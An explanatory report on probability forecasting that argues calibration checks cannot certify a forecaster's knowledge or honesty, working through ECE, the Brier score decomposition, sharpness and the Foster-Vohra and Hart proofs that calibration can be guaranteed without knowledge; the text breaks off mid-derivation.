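# Why calibration checks alone cannot certify an honest or informative forecaster

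## What a calibration check measures and what it is asked to certify

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. Much of the theory grew up around weather forecasting, but researchers also use calibration to judge prediction markets, political pundits and machine-learning models. Calibration checks are appealing because an evaluator needs only a record of the forecasts and outcomes. But because the check uses nothing else, a forecaster that knows nothing about the events can pass it, and so can one that does not report what it believes.

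A forecast that it will rain tomorrow turns out right or wrong by the next evening. If the forecast is instead a 70% chance of rain, no single day can prove it wrong, and Foster and Hart (2021) point out in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* that this holds for any probability strictly between 0 and 1. A long record can show that such forecasts were poor. If the forecaster said 70% on two hundred days and it rained on ninety of them, 70% was a poor description of those two hundred days.

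A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) gives the definition of calibration that later authors quote. It considers a long, in principle infinite, sequence of daily rain forecasts. For each value ω, p is the proportion of rainy days among those on which the stated probability of rain was close to ω. The plot of p against ω is the forecaster's calibration curve, and the forecaster is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal, p = ω. This definition does not refer to the "true" probability of rain on a given day. Dawid regarded that as an advantage, because defining such a probability would require picking out a set of days identical in every relevant respect, and he doubted that anyone could do so or that two forecasters would agree on the set.

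A rough calibration curve appeared in print long before the definition of calibration. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 rain forecasts into five ranges. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20%, 10% of those from 20% to 39%, 29% of those from 40% to 59%, 40% of those from 60% to 79%, and only half of those at 80% or above. It rained more often after higher forecasts, but forecasts of 20% or more were too high, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

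### The calibration score and the expected calibration error

To turn the curve into a single number, an evaluator averages the gaps between the curve and the diagonal. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, define the calibration score as the average squared gap between each stated probability and the observed frequency at that probability, with each gap weighted by how often the forecaster used that probability. Let t be the number of days, n(p) the number of days on which the forecast was p, and ā(p) the fraction of those days on which it rained. Then

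$$K=\sum_p \frac{n(p)}{t}\,\bigl(\bar a(p)-p\bigr)^2 .$$

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the same average with absolute gaps in place of squared ones:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_p \frac{n(p)}{t}\,\bigl|\bar a(p)-p\bigr| .$$

The calibration score and expected calibration error (ECE) are both zero for a perfectly calibrated record. Statisticians also call the calibration score reliability. ECE is the more common of the two in machine learning.

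Suppose that over ten days a forecaster says 30% five times and 80% five times. It rains on one of the 30% days and on three of the 80% days.

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Observed frequency | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Each forecast value covers half of the days, so the calibration score is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.025 and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. An ECE of 0.15 means the forecasts differed from the observed frequencies by 15 percentage points on average.

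### Why a check needs many forecasts, and what bins do

This ten-day record is compatible with perfect calibration. Suppose that 30% and 80% were exactly the right chances and that the days were independent. Rain would still fall on three or fewer of the five 80% days about 26% of the time, and five days cannot produce a frequency of 30%. When the stated probability p is exactly right, chance alone produces an average squared gap of p(1 − p)/n over n days. For these ten days, the expected calibration score is therefore 0.037, which is larger than the 0.025 in the example. Over a thousand days, divided between the two forecasts in the same way, chance would contribute only 0.00037, and a score of 0.025 would be strong evidence that the forecasts were miscalibrated.

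A calibration check needs many forecasts at the same value. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, note that the intuitive definition is meaningless when no forecast repeats. If a forecaster says 29% exactly once, the observed frequency at 29% is either 0 or 1, so it differs from the forecast by at least 0.29, however good the forecast was. They suggest restricting the forecaster to a fixed list of values, which makes little difference in meteorology, where many forecasters already round to one decimal place.

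A machine-learning model usually outputs a number such as 0.7134, which may never recur, so evaluators group forecasts into bins. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and compare the average forecast in each interval with how often the event occurred for those forecasts. Brier's five ranges were bins. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) traces a common choice, fifteen intervals of equal width, to two influential papers from 2015 and 2017.

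The result of a calibration check also depends on how the forecasts are binned. With too few bins, errors can cancel. Suppose one bin holds equal numbers of 62% forecasts that come true 78% of the time and 78% forecasts that come true 62% of the time. The average forecast and the frequency are both 70%, so the bin's gap is zero. The 2019 paper reports that this kind of cancellation led to underestimates of calibration error with fifteen bins for some of its models and data sets. With too many bins, each holds only a few cases, and gaps appear by chance, as in the ten-day example.

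*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that the number of bins that best balances the error from binning against the error from limited data grows with the cube root of the number of forecasts. Even with that many bins, the bound on the estimation error shrinks only as one over the cube root of the number of forecasts, so halving it takes roughly eight times as many forecasts. When forecasts take only a limited set of values, correcting for chance reduces the data required. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that for a model with B possible outputs, the usual estimate of the squared calibration error requires a sample proportional to B, whereas an estimate that subtracts the expected contribution of chance requires one proportional to the square root of B.

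A more awkward problem is that ECE can jump when the forecasts barely change. This example is adapted from a survey by Gopalan and Hu (2025), *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. Suppose it rains every second day and a forecaster says 50% every day. Its ECE is zero. Now suppose it says 51% on the days that turn out wet and 49% on the days that turn out dry. Every 51% day was wet and every 49% day was dry, so the ECE rises to 0.49, although no forecast changed by more than one percentage point. Binning the forecasts removes the jump only for some choices of bins. With ten equal bins, 50% is the border between two bins, so the two forecasts fall on opposite sides and the ECE stays at 0.49. With fifteen equal bins, both forecasts fall into the middle one, which runs from about 46.7% to 53.3%, and the ECE returns to zero. An ECE reported without the number of bins and the number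 of forecasts is therefore rather uninformative. Gopalan and Hu describe smoother measures that avoid the jump.

### What people infer from a passed check

Estimation problems aside, people commonly draw three conclusions from a record long enough to show beyond dispute that a forecaster is calibrated. The first is that its numbers match frequencies, so a future 70% can be read as 70% if conditions stay the same. The second is that it knows something about the weather, or is *informative*, meaning that its forecasts separate more likely cases from less likely ones. The third is that it is *honest*, meaning that it reports the probability it actually believes.

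A calibration check measures only how well forecasts match observed frequencies. The formulas above use only forecasts and outcomes, so they do not measure what the forecaster knew or believed. Dawid remarked that calibration is not sufficient for good forecasts, since a forecaster who always quoted the long-run frequency of rain would also be calibrated. He described calibration as a property that people often take to be a minimal requirement. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) makes the stronger claim that calibration alone cannot distinguish true expertise from uninformative procedures.

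Suppose two forecasters both say 80% on the same five days. One believes 80%, while the other believes 95% but lowers its number because it expects the lower figure to look better on its record. Their records are identical, so any formula applied to those records gives the honest and the dishonest forecaster the same result. Dawid mentions the forecaster who tries to "cheat" by quoting probabilities other than its own to improve its apparent calibration, and he thought this possible to a limited extent. Brier had worried in 1950 about forecasters "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to analyse the weather.

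Calibration came to stand in for knowledge and honesty because both have implications for calibration. A forecaster that knows the probabilities by which the weather comes about, and states them, will be calibrated in the long run. The main theorem of Dawid's paper is a similar result about belief. It shows that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain that its own forecasts will turn out calibrated. But neither the theorem nor common sense justifies the reverse inference, from calibration to knowledge or honesty. Failing a calibration check isn't a sign of deceit either, since a sincere forecaster with a bad model of the weather will fail.

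Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is the correspondence between a forecaster's judgments and its forecasts, quality is the correspondence between forecasts and observations, and value is the benefit users get from acting on the forecasts. Honesty is the same as consistency, and calibration and informativeness are both aspects of quality.

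If no formula can read beliefs off a record, an evaluator can still choose a score that makes it costly to misreport them. A strictly proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best only when the forecaster reports its true belief, and the usual example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that such rules encourage the forecaster to be honest, which is a claim about incentives and not about detection. In the ten-day example the Brier score is 0.225, of which the calibration score makes up 0.025 and the remainder reflects how well the forecaster sorted the days. (Brier's own formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large.)

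### The case for calibration

Calibration is still useful, and its defenders make a practical argument for it. In their 2021 paper, Foster and Hart describe a traveller who hears the local rain forecast in a strange city. The locals may be content with a forecast on any scale, since experience has taught them which numbers mean they should take an umbrella. The traveller lacks that experience, but if forecasts in every city are calibrated, the traveller can use one rule everywhere, such as taking an umbrella when the forecast is above 70%. Different travellers can use the same forecast with different thresholds, such as 20% for a timid person and 99% for an outdoors person.

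Gopalan and Hu show why calibration matters for decisions by assigning a loss to each bad outcome. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught without one in the rain has a loss of 0.9, then when the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) from carrying and 0.9 × p from not carrying. Carrying is therefore at least as good whenever p is at least 0.1. With a calibrated forecaster, using the forecast as p gives the right average losses for each group of days with the same forecast, because it does rain on 30% of the days labelled 30%. But if it rains on 20% of the days labelled 5%, a traveller who believes the label leaves the umbrella behind and has an average loss of 0.18 a day, compared with 0.08 from carrying it.

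Gopalan and Hu prove that if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, then for any decision and any payoffs, a user who treats the forecasts as true probabilities does as well as any user who bases the choice on those forecasts alone. Conversely, if taking the forecasts at face value is optimal for every decision problem, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But this guarantee only compares users who have the same forecasts. If it rains on 40% of days in a city and the forecast is 40% every day, someone who finds an umbrella worth carrying at that probability will carry one every day, including the six days in ten when it doesn't rain.

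Foster and Hart extend the argument to firms. A forecasting team can decide whether a neural network beats a regression, and a decision team can handle costs and constraints, without either understanding the other's work, as long as the probabilities passed between them are calibrated. They tell a story about a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was not calibrated, so the team placing orders had learned to buy more than its forecasts indicated. When the firm switched to a neural network that was more accurate and calibrated, it lost money until the ordering team unlearned this habit. Had both models been calibrated, the better one would have paid off immediately.

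Foster and Hart argue that users can correct a miscalibrated forecast at a single point in time, by reading every 70% as 40% if that is how often the event has followed. They add that the right correction may change over time, so a rule that a traveller learns on a first visit may fail on the second.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defends calibration without relying on infinite sequences. He uses a looser criterion, under which forecasts are calibrated on a finite set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. The ten-day forecaster fails this criterion over the full ten days, since its forecasts add up to 5.5 rainy days and it rained on 4. Höltgen shows that when the criterion holds within each group of events that matter equally to the user, the user can calculate the total payoff of each course of action in advance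 and choose the one with the highest total. This is what a gambler or an insurer who faces many similar bets needs. Höltgen acknowledges that users can learn from calibrated forecasts how many of the events will occur, but not which ones.

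## Calibrated forecasts that carry no information

Suppose it rains on odd days and stays dry on even days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another gives 50% every day. Foster and Hart use this pair to show how little one can learn from a calibration score. Over any even number of days, both forecasters have a calibration score of zero. (Over an odd number of days t, the constant forecaster's score is 1/(4t²), which soon becomes negligible.) Yet people can use the alternating forecasts to decide which days to take an umbrella, while the constant forecast tells them only that it rains half the time.

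The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters. It is 0 for the alternating forecaster, which is right every day, and 0.25 for the constant forecaster, because a forecast of 50% is off by 0.5 whether it rains or not. Foster and Hart also consider a forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. Its calibration score is 0.0625, the worst of the three, because rain follows every forecast of 75% and no forecast of 25%. Its Brier score is also 0.0625, a quarter of the constant forecaster's. Anyone who had watched this forecaster for a week or two could learn that a forecast of 75% means certain rain.

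### Sorting and labelling

Foster and Hart divide forecasting into two tasks. A forecaster sorts days into groups by giving every day in a group the same forecast, and labels each group with a probability. The calibration score measures only the accuracy of the labels. The refinement score measures the sorting as the average variance of the outcomes within each group, which is zero when every group is all rain or all dry.

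The Brier score is the sum of the two. Let ā(p) again be the frequency of rain on the days when the forecast was p. If a is the outcome on one of those days, its distance from the forecast is

$$a-p=\bigl(a-\bar a(p)\bigr)+\bigl(\bar a(p)-p\bigr).$$

Squaring this and averaging over the group produces two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from a group's own average add up to zero. The average squared error in the group is therefore ā(p)(1 − ā(p)), which is the variance of the outcomes, plus the squared gap between the label and the frequency. Weighting each group by its share of the t days gives

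$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_p \frac{n(p)}{t}\,\bar a(p)\bigl(1-\bar a(p)\bigr)}_{\text{refinement score}}+\underbrace{\sum_p \frac{n(p)}{t}\bigl(\bar a(p)-p\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration score}} .$$

In the ten-day record, rain fell on 20% of the days with a 30% forecast and 60% of the days with an 80% forecast. The variances are 0.16 and 0.24, and their average, the refinement score, is 0.20. Adding the calibration score of 0.025 gives the Brier score of 0.225.

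The refinement score depends partly on the weather, since some places are harder to forecast than others. If b is the base rate, the variance of all the outcomes taken together is b(1 − b), which meteorologists call uncertainty. This variance splits into the variance within the groups, which is the refinement score, and the spread of the groups' frequencies around the base rate, which is the resolution:

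$$\text{resolution}=\sum_p \frac{n(p)}{t}\bigl(\bar a(p)-b\bigr)^2 .$$

Substituting for the refinement score gives the three-part form, where reliability is the calibration score:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+b(1-b).$$

Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, traces the two-part form to Sanders in 1963 and the three-part form to Murphy in 1973. Sanders used "resolution" for the variance within groups, which a forecaster wants to be low. Murphy used it for the spread between groups, which a forecaster wants to be high, and this report follows his usage. Murphy's version separates what the forecaster controls from what nature determines. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, writes that it became a standard tool in meteorology and spread to psychology, but that few statisticians or econometricians knew it.

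### Three forecasters and a thousand questions

Three forecasters assign probabilities to the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, of which 300 resolve yes. Forecaster A says 0.3 every time. Forecaster B splits the questions in half and says 0.1 for one half and 0.5 for the other, and the events happen at exactly those rates. Forecaster C splits the questions the same way but says 0.2 and 0.6.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Yes answers | ECE | Calibration score | Refinement score | Resolution | Brier score |
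|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 on all 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.1 on 500, 0.5 on 500 | 50 and 250 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.2 on 500, 0.6 on 500 | 50 and 250 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

A and B tie on ECE and C comes last, but C beats A on the Brier score. C's forecasts are ten percentage points too high on every question, but unlike A's, they are higher for questions that are more likely to resolve yes.

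C's fault is also easier to repair. Subtracting 0.1 from each of C's forecasts turns them into B's. Foster and Hart show that the refinement score is the lowest Brier score that anyone can reach by changing a forecaster's labels while keeping its groups. For C that minimum is 0.17. A is already at its minimum of 0.21, because it has only one group and that group already has the best label. (The repair uses the finished record, but Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can achieve nearly the same gain as it goes along.)

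The difference matters to people who act on the forecasts. Suppose the questions are about rain, with losses taken from an example by Höltgen: 1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 for getting caught without one. Carrying an umbrella then has the lower expected loss when the chance of rain is above 25%. A's followers carry one every day and lose 0.7 a day on average. B's followers carry one only on the 50% days and lose 0.4. C's followers also lose 0.4, because C's forecasts of 20% and 60% fall on the same sides of the threshold as B's 10% and 50%.

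Some users would still be better off with A than with C. If a user loses 0.55 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.45 by getting wet, carrying one is worthwhile only when the chance of rain is above 55%. Users who follow C carry one on the days labelled 60%, when it actually rains 50% of the time, and lose 0.16 a day on average. Users who follow A never carry one and lose 0.135. But if users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each user's two losses add up to 1, their average loss is half the Brier score. As a group, they do better with C, which has the lower Brier score.

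### The base rate and the constant 50%

A's forecasts convey only the base rate, like those of Dawid's forecaster who always quoted the long-run frequency of rain. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983), DeGroot and Fienberg call such a forecaster "well-calibrated but clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the base rate.

Knowing the base rate is still an achievement in some fields. Yates gives the example of defaults on personal loans. Most people have little idea how common these are, so a constant forecast from an experienced banker would probably be much closer to the truth than one from a layperson. The Brier score of a constant forecast c is b(1 − b) + (c − b)², so the penalty for not knowing the base rate is the squared distance from it. On the 1,000 questions, a forecaster that always said 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25 and an ECE of 0.2, and would fail a calibration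 check. (There are ways to guarantee calibration in the long run without knowing the base rate, as Foster and Vohra proved in 1998.)

The constant 50% forecaster passes, however, if the question set includes each question together with its negation. Suppose the set asks both "Will it rain on Monday?" and "Will it stay dry on Monday?", and so on for every question. Exactly one question in each pair resolves yes, so half of the 2,000 questions do, whatever happens. A forecaster that says 50% to everything then has an ECE of exactly zero, and the same would be true with far fewer questions. This also happens when a set of sports forecasts lists every match twice, once for each team to win, if there are no draws.

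Adding the negations does not change the Brier score of a forecaster whose probabilities add up, because it assigns 1 − p to the negation of a question to which it assigned p, and the squared error is the same for both. A's Brier score on the doubled set is still 0.21, against 0.25 for the constant 50% forecaster. But A's resolution rises from zero to 0.04, because it now gives 0.3 to half of the questions and 0.7 to the other half, and the base rate of the doubled set is 50%. Whether a forecaster counts as informative therefore depends on which questions the evaluator pools.

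To compare forecasters across different sets of questions, evaluators often use a skill score, which is the proportion by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on that of a constant base-rate forecast:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{Brier}}{b(1-b)}=\frac{\text{resolution}-\text{reliability}}{b(1-b)} .$$

On the original 1,000 questions, the skill scores are zero for A, 19% for B, 14% for C and −19% for the constant 50% forecaster. By the formula, a forecaster's skill score is positive only if its resolution exceeds its calibration score. Passing a calibration check therefore only avoids a deduction from the skill score.

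Yates shows why the comparison with the base rate is necessary. One diagnostician has a Brier score of 0.13 on a pool of patients of whom 10% have the disease, and another has a score of 0.23 on a pool in which 45% have it. The first has the lower, and so better, score, but would have scored 0.09 by saying 10% for every patient. The second did slightly better than the 0.2475 available from saying 45% every time. Their skill scores are −44% and 7%.

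A skill score of zero does not prove that a forecaster is at fault, since the outcomes may be unpredictable. Foster and Hart note that if each day has an independent 50% chance of rain, every forecaster's refinement score will be close to 0.25. An expert can do better only where the weather has a pattern. If rain usually comes in spells of exactly two days, a forecaster who notices this can forecast a 90% or 10% chance of rain on some days, and the variance of outcomes within each of those two groups falls to 0.09.

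Chance can also raise measured resolution. A forecaster that never repeats a number puts each question in its own group, so its measured resolution is as high as possible even if it picks the numbers at random. Forecasts scattered at random over the 101 whole percentages from 0% to 100% would have an expected resolution of about 0.021 on the 1,000 questions, half of B's. The Brier score does not have this problem because chance adds about as much to the calibration score as to the resolution.

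### When one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another

DeGroot and Fienberg compare calibrated forecasters without choosing a score. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if its forecasts alone, with random draws if necessary, can be used to generate forecasts with the other's calibration and mix of probabilities. B is more refined than A because anyone who sees B's forecasts can ignore them and say 0.3, but nobody can turn A's forecasts into B's, since A's don't show which questions belong in which half. The least refined forecaster always states the base rate, and the most refined one says only 0% or 100% and is always right.

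This ordering leaves many pairs of forecasters unranked. Suppose forecaster D assigns probability 0 to 250 of the questions, none of which resolve yes, and 0.4 to the other 750, of which 300 do. D is calibrated, but neither B nor D is more refined than the other. Someone who takes precautions at any risk above 5% gains from D, which identifies 250 safe cases, but not from B. If their threshold were 45%, they would gain from B's forecasts of 0.5 but not from D.

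DeGroot and Fienberg point out that a strictly proper scoring rule completes the ordering by ranking every pair of forecasters, and that it always puts the more refined of two calibrated forecasters ahead. But the ranking of the remaining pairs depends on the rule. The Brier score favours B (0.17) over D (0.18), while the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, favours D (0.505) over B (0.509). Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that the score under every proper rule splits into calibration and refinement, but that refinement scores under different rules need not move together. Calibration depends less on the rule, since a forecaster whose calibration score tends to zero under the Brier score also has one that tends to zero under every bounded proper rule.

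Averaging calibrated forecasts can also produce uncalibrated ones. DeGroot and Fienberg consider averaging the forecasts of the most refined and least refined calibrated forecasters. With a base rate of 30%, the average is 65% when the event is going to happen and 15% when it is not. The averaged forecasts have an ECE of 0.21, so they fail a calibration check that A passes. But they perfectly separate events that happen from those that don't, and their Brier score is 0.0525, a quarter of A's.

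### The sharpest forecasts subject to calibration

A probabilistic forecast of a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature or next year's inflation, is a whole distribution. The usual calibration check is to compute, for each forecast, the share of the distribution that lay below the value that occurred. If the forecasts are right, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, tested this check in a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a state of the atmosphere from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution centred on that state, also with variance 1.

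An ideal forecaster knew the state and issued the correct distribution every time. A "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes, with mean 0 and variance 2, and issued that every time. Both passed the calibration check, although the climatological forecaster's 90% ranges were 4.65 units wide, compared with 3.29 for the ideal forecaster. A third forecaster, who handed each task at random to one of three biased students, also passed because the students' errors nearly cancelled out.

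Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend maximising sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, subject to calibration. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a forecaster can be sharp without being accurate. One that said 0% or 100% at random on the 1,000 questions would be as sharp as possible and have an expected Brier score of 0.5. Calibration makes sharpness meaningful because, for calibrated forecasts of yes-or-no events, each forecast equals the frequency in its group. The variance of the forecasts is then the resolution, which is 0.04 for B and zero for A. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the recommendation, on the grounds that calibrated forecasts can be uninformative if they aren't sharp, and that sharpness is untrustworthy without calibration.

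Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that following this rule is equivalent to making ideal forecasts. Pal (2009) proved a weak form of the conjecture in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*. Pohle reports that Tsyplakov proved the principle in 2011 for a precise notion of calibration, which is the ordinary one for yes-or-no events. Pohle adds that Tsyplakov doubted the principle's practical value because it applies only to perfectly calibrated forecasts. Read strictly, the rule would admit A and exclude C, although C has the better Brier score. Pohle argues that forecasters may often face a trade-off between gaining resolution and avoiding miscalibration, and proposes that they pursue both together, which amounts to minimising the Brier score.

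Pohle applied the decomposition to real economic forecasts. The average forecasts of inflation and growth in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters showed no signs of miscalibration for either the current quarter or the next. But the forecasts for the next quarter were much less accurate because they had lower resolution, and a calibration check would not have detected this difference.

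## How a forecaster with no knowledge can guarantee calibration

A constant forecast passes a calibration check only if it matches the base rate. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, not even the base rate, can still guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather turns out to be. The game theorist Sergiu Hart recalls that they wrote up the result in 1991 but published it only seven years later, after many journals had rejected it without review because it "cannot be true".

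### The forecaster and the rainmaker

Foster and Vohra treat forecasting as a game. Every day the forecaster chooses a probability of rain, and an opponent, whom later authors call the rainmaker, chooses whether it rains. Neither sees the other's choice before making their own, but both learn and remember what happened. The forecaster wants a low calibration error and the rainmaker wants a high one. The rainmaker represents the worst case, so a guarantee against every rainmaker also holds for any real climate, including one that changes without warning.

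A forecaster that does not randomise loses this game. If it follows a fixed rule, the record up to yesterday determines today's forecast. A rainmaker who knows the rule can work out the forecast in advance, then make it rain if the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Each forecast is then at least 0.5 away from the observed frequency, so the ECE is at least 0.5 however long the game lasts. Foster and Hart trace this result to Dawid in 1982 and Oakes in 1985. It applies to any fixed rule, from quoting the frequency of rain so far to running an elaborate statistical model. The rainmaker can even simulate the rule and write down the whole sequence of weather before the first day.

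By choosing its forecasts at random, a forecaster can stay calibrated even against a rainmaker who tries to spoil its record. Foster and Hart give the example of forecasting 70% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. The rainmaker may know these odds, but it must choose the weather before it learns which forecast was drawn. In their 2011 article, Foster and Vohra quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who explains that the more forecasts nature tries to make look bad at once, the more room forecasters have to look good. Rain that worsens the record of one forecast may improve that of another.

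The theorem guarantees a randomised procedure that works against every rainmaker. For any ε > 0, the probability that its calibration score is below ε eventually exceeds 1 − ε. The procedure needs only the record of past forecasts and outcomes.

### Hart's proof

During a lecture by Foster in 1995, Hart found a short proof that a forecaster with no knowledge can guarantee calibration, and he later wrote it out in full. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2023) first gives the forecaster an unfair advantage, then shows that the advantage is unnecessary.

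The number of days, T, is fixed, and the forecaster can use only N evenly spaced probabilities, 1/(2N), 3/(2N) and so on up to (2N − 1)/(2N). With N = 10, these are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Every probability lies within 1/(2N) of one of them.

Now suppose the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds of any random choices but not their outcomes. Each day it can calculate the chance of rain, given everything that has happened so far, and announce the nearest forecast on the list. Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2N), so it adds at most 1/(2N) to the ECE.

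The rest of the error comes from chance. Take the n days on which the forecaster announced a particular number. On each of them, the outcome (1 or 0) differs from the true chance of rain by an amount that averages zero and has a variance of at most 1/4. These differences are uncorrelated from day to day, because each one averages zero whatever happened before. The variance of their sum is therefore at most n/4, and the sum is typically no larger than √n/2. Adding up these sums over the N forecasts gives the largest total when the forecaster uses all of them equally often, T/N days each, and that total is √(NT)/2. Dividing by T turns it into an average per day. Averaged over all the random choices, then,

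$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}]\le \frac{1}{2N}+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{N}{T}} .$$

If T is at least N³, the second term is also at most 1/(2N), and the total is at most 1/N. So 1,000 days (less than three years) are enough for an expected ECE of 0.1, and a million days (more than 2,700 years) are enough for 0.01. A more careful estimate by Hart reduces the 1,000 days to 760, but the number of days still grows as N³. If the chances of rain are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each of the N forecasts is used on only T/N days, and it takes about N² days to bring the chance error at one forecast down to 1/N, so the total is about N³ days.

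The argument so far shows that for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a reply that keeps the expected ECE at or below 1/N. This is unsurprising, since a forecaster that knows the true chances ought to be calibrated. The surprising last step uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, to show that a single forecasting strategy keeps the expected ECE at or below 1/N against every rainmaker.

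Hart points out that this inference is usually a fallacy. For example, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. The inference is valid for games in which both players may randomise and each has finitely many strategies to randomise over. Matching pennies shows why randomising matters. Two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match. If the first player knows the odds with which the second shows heads, it can win at least half the time by showing the likelier side. Without that knowledge, any fixed choice could lose every time, but tossing the coin wins half the time against any opponent. Having finitely many strategies also matters. In a game where the player who names the higher whole number wins, there is a good reply to every known strategy, but no strategy is good against all of them. To keep the number of strategies finite, the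 proof starts by fixing the list of forecasts and the number of days.

The proof yields a strategy for a forecaster who knows nothing about the rainmaker, with the same guarantee that the proof gives a forecaster who knows the rainmaker's odds exactly. Foster and Vohra conclude in their 2011 article that, by the calibration criterion, a forecaster with no meteorological knowledge would be indistinguishable from one that knew the distribution governing the weather.

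Hart's proof shows that such a strategy exists but does not construct it. Searching for it directly is infeasible because there are too many possible strategies. In Foster and Vohra's version of the proof, a forecaster choosing among k + 1 possible forecasts over t days has (k + 1) raised to the power 2ᵗ − 1 deterministic strategies. For eleven forecasts and ten days, that number has 1,066 digits.

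### A procedure simple enough to run by hand

Foster and Hart's 2021 paper contains a procedure for yes-or-no events that needs only a tally. The forecaster uses the forecasts 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each one it keeps track of the error e, which is the observed frequency of rain on the days it used that forecast, minus the forecast. A positive error means that it rained too often. The error of an unused forecast counts as zero, and in the first few days the forecaster tries each forecast once. After that it follows two instructions:

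- If some forecast has an error of exactly zero, announce it.
- Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts such that the lower one has a positive error and the upper one a negative error. Choose between them at random, with odds that make the two errors cancel on average.

Such a pair always exists. The error at a forecast of 0% cannot be negative, because it can't rain on less than 0% of days, and the error at 100% cannot be positive. If no error is zero, the sign must change from positive to negative somewhere in between.

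The table follows the procedure for eight days with N = 4, so the possible forecasts are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The rainmaker uses the strategy that defeats every fixed rule, which is to make it rain if the forecast is below 50%. When the forecaster randomises between two forecasts, the rainmaker applies this test to the likelier one.

| Day | Possible forecasts | Announced | Weather | Rainy days at this forecast | Error at this forecast | ECE so far |
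|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | rain | 1 of 1 | +1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | rain | 1 of 1 | +0.75 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | dry | 0 of 1 | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | dry | 0 of 1 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | dry | 0 of 1 | −1.00 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 25% (odds 0.4) or 50% (0.6) | 50% | dry | 0 of 2 | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 25% (0.4) or 50% (0.6) | 25% | dry | 1 of 2 | +0.25 | 0.61 |
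| 8 | 25% (0.67) or 50% (0.33) | 50% | rain | 1 of 3 | −0.17 | 0.47 |

For the first five days the forecasts are predictable, and the rainmaker wins every time. On day 6 the error changes sign between 25%, where it is +0.75, and 50%, where it is −0.50. The forecaster announces 25% with probability 0.4 and 50% with probability 0.6. These probabilities balance the two errors, because 0.4 × 0.75 equals 0.6 × 0.50. Rain would make the record at 25% worse and the record at 50% better, and dry weather would do the reverse. The rainmaker guesses the forecast correctly on day 6 but not on days 7 and 8. If the rainmaker had guessed correctly on all three days, the ECE would have fallen more slowly and been 0.69 after day 8.

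Luck stops mattering over a long run, and the algebra shows why. Multiply the calibration score by the number of days t, which gives the sum of n(x)e(x)² over all the forecasts x. If the forecaster announces c on a new day and the outcome is a, this sum changes by

$$2e(c)(a-c)-e(c)^2+\frac{(a-\bar a(c))^2}{n(c)+1},$$

where n(c) and ā(c) are the count and the frequency before that day. The last term shrinks as the forecaster uses c more often. Over t days such terms add up to something that grows only like the logarithm of t, which is negligible after dividing by t.

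The first term is the dangerous one, since it is positive when today's error has the same sign as past errors. Let the two candidates be c₁ and c₂ = c₁ + 1/N, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. On average over the random choice, the first term is

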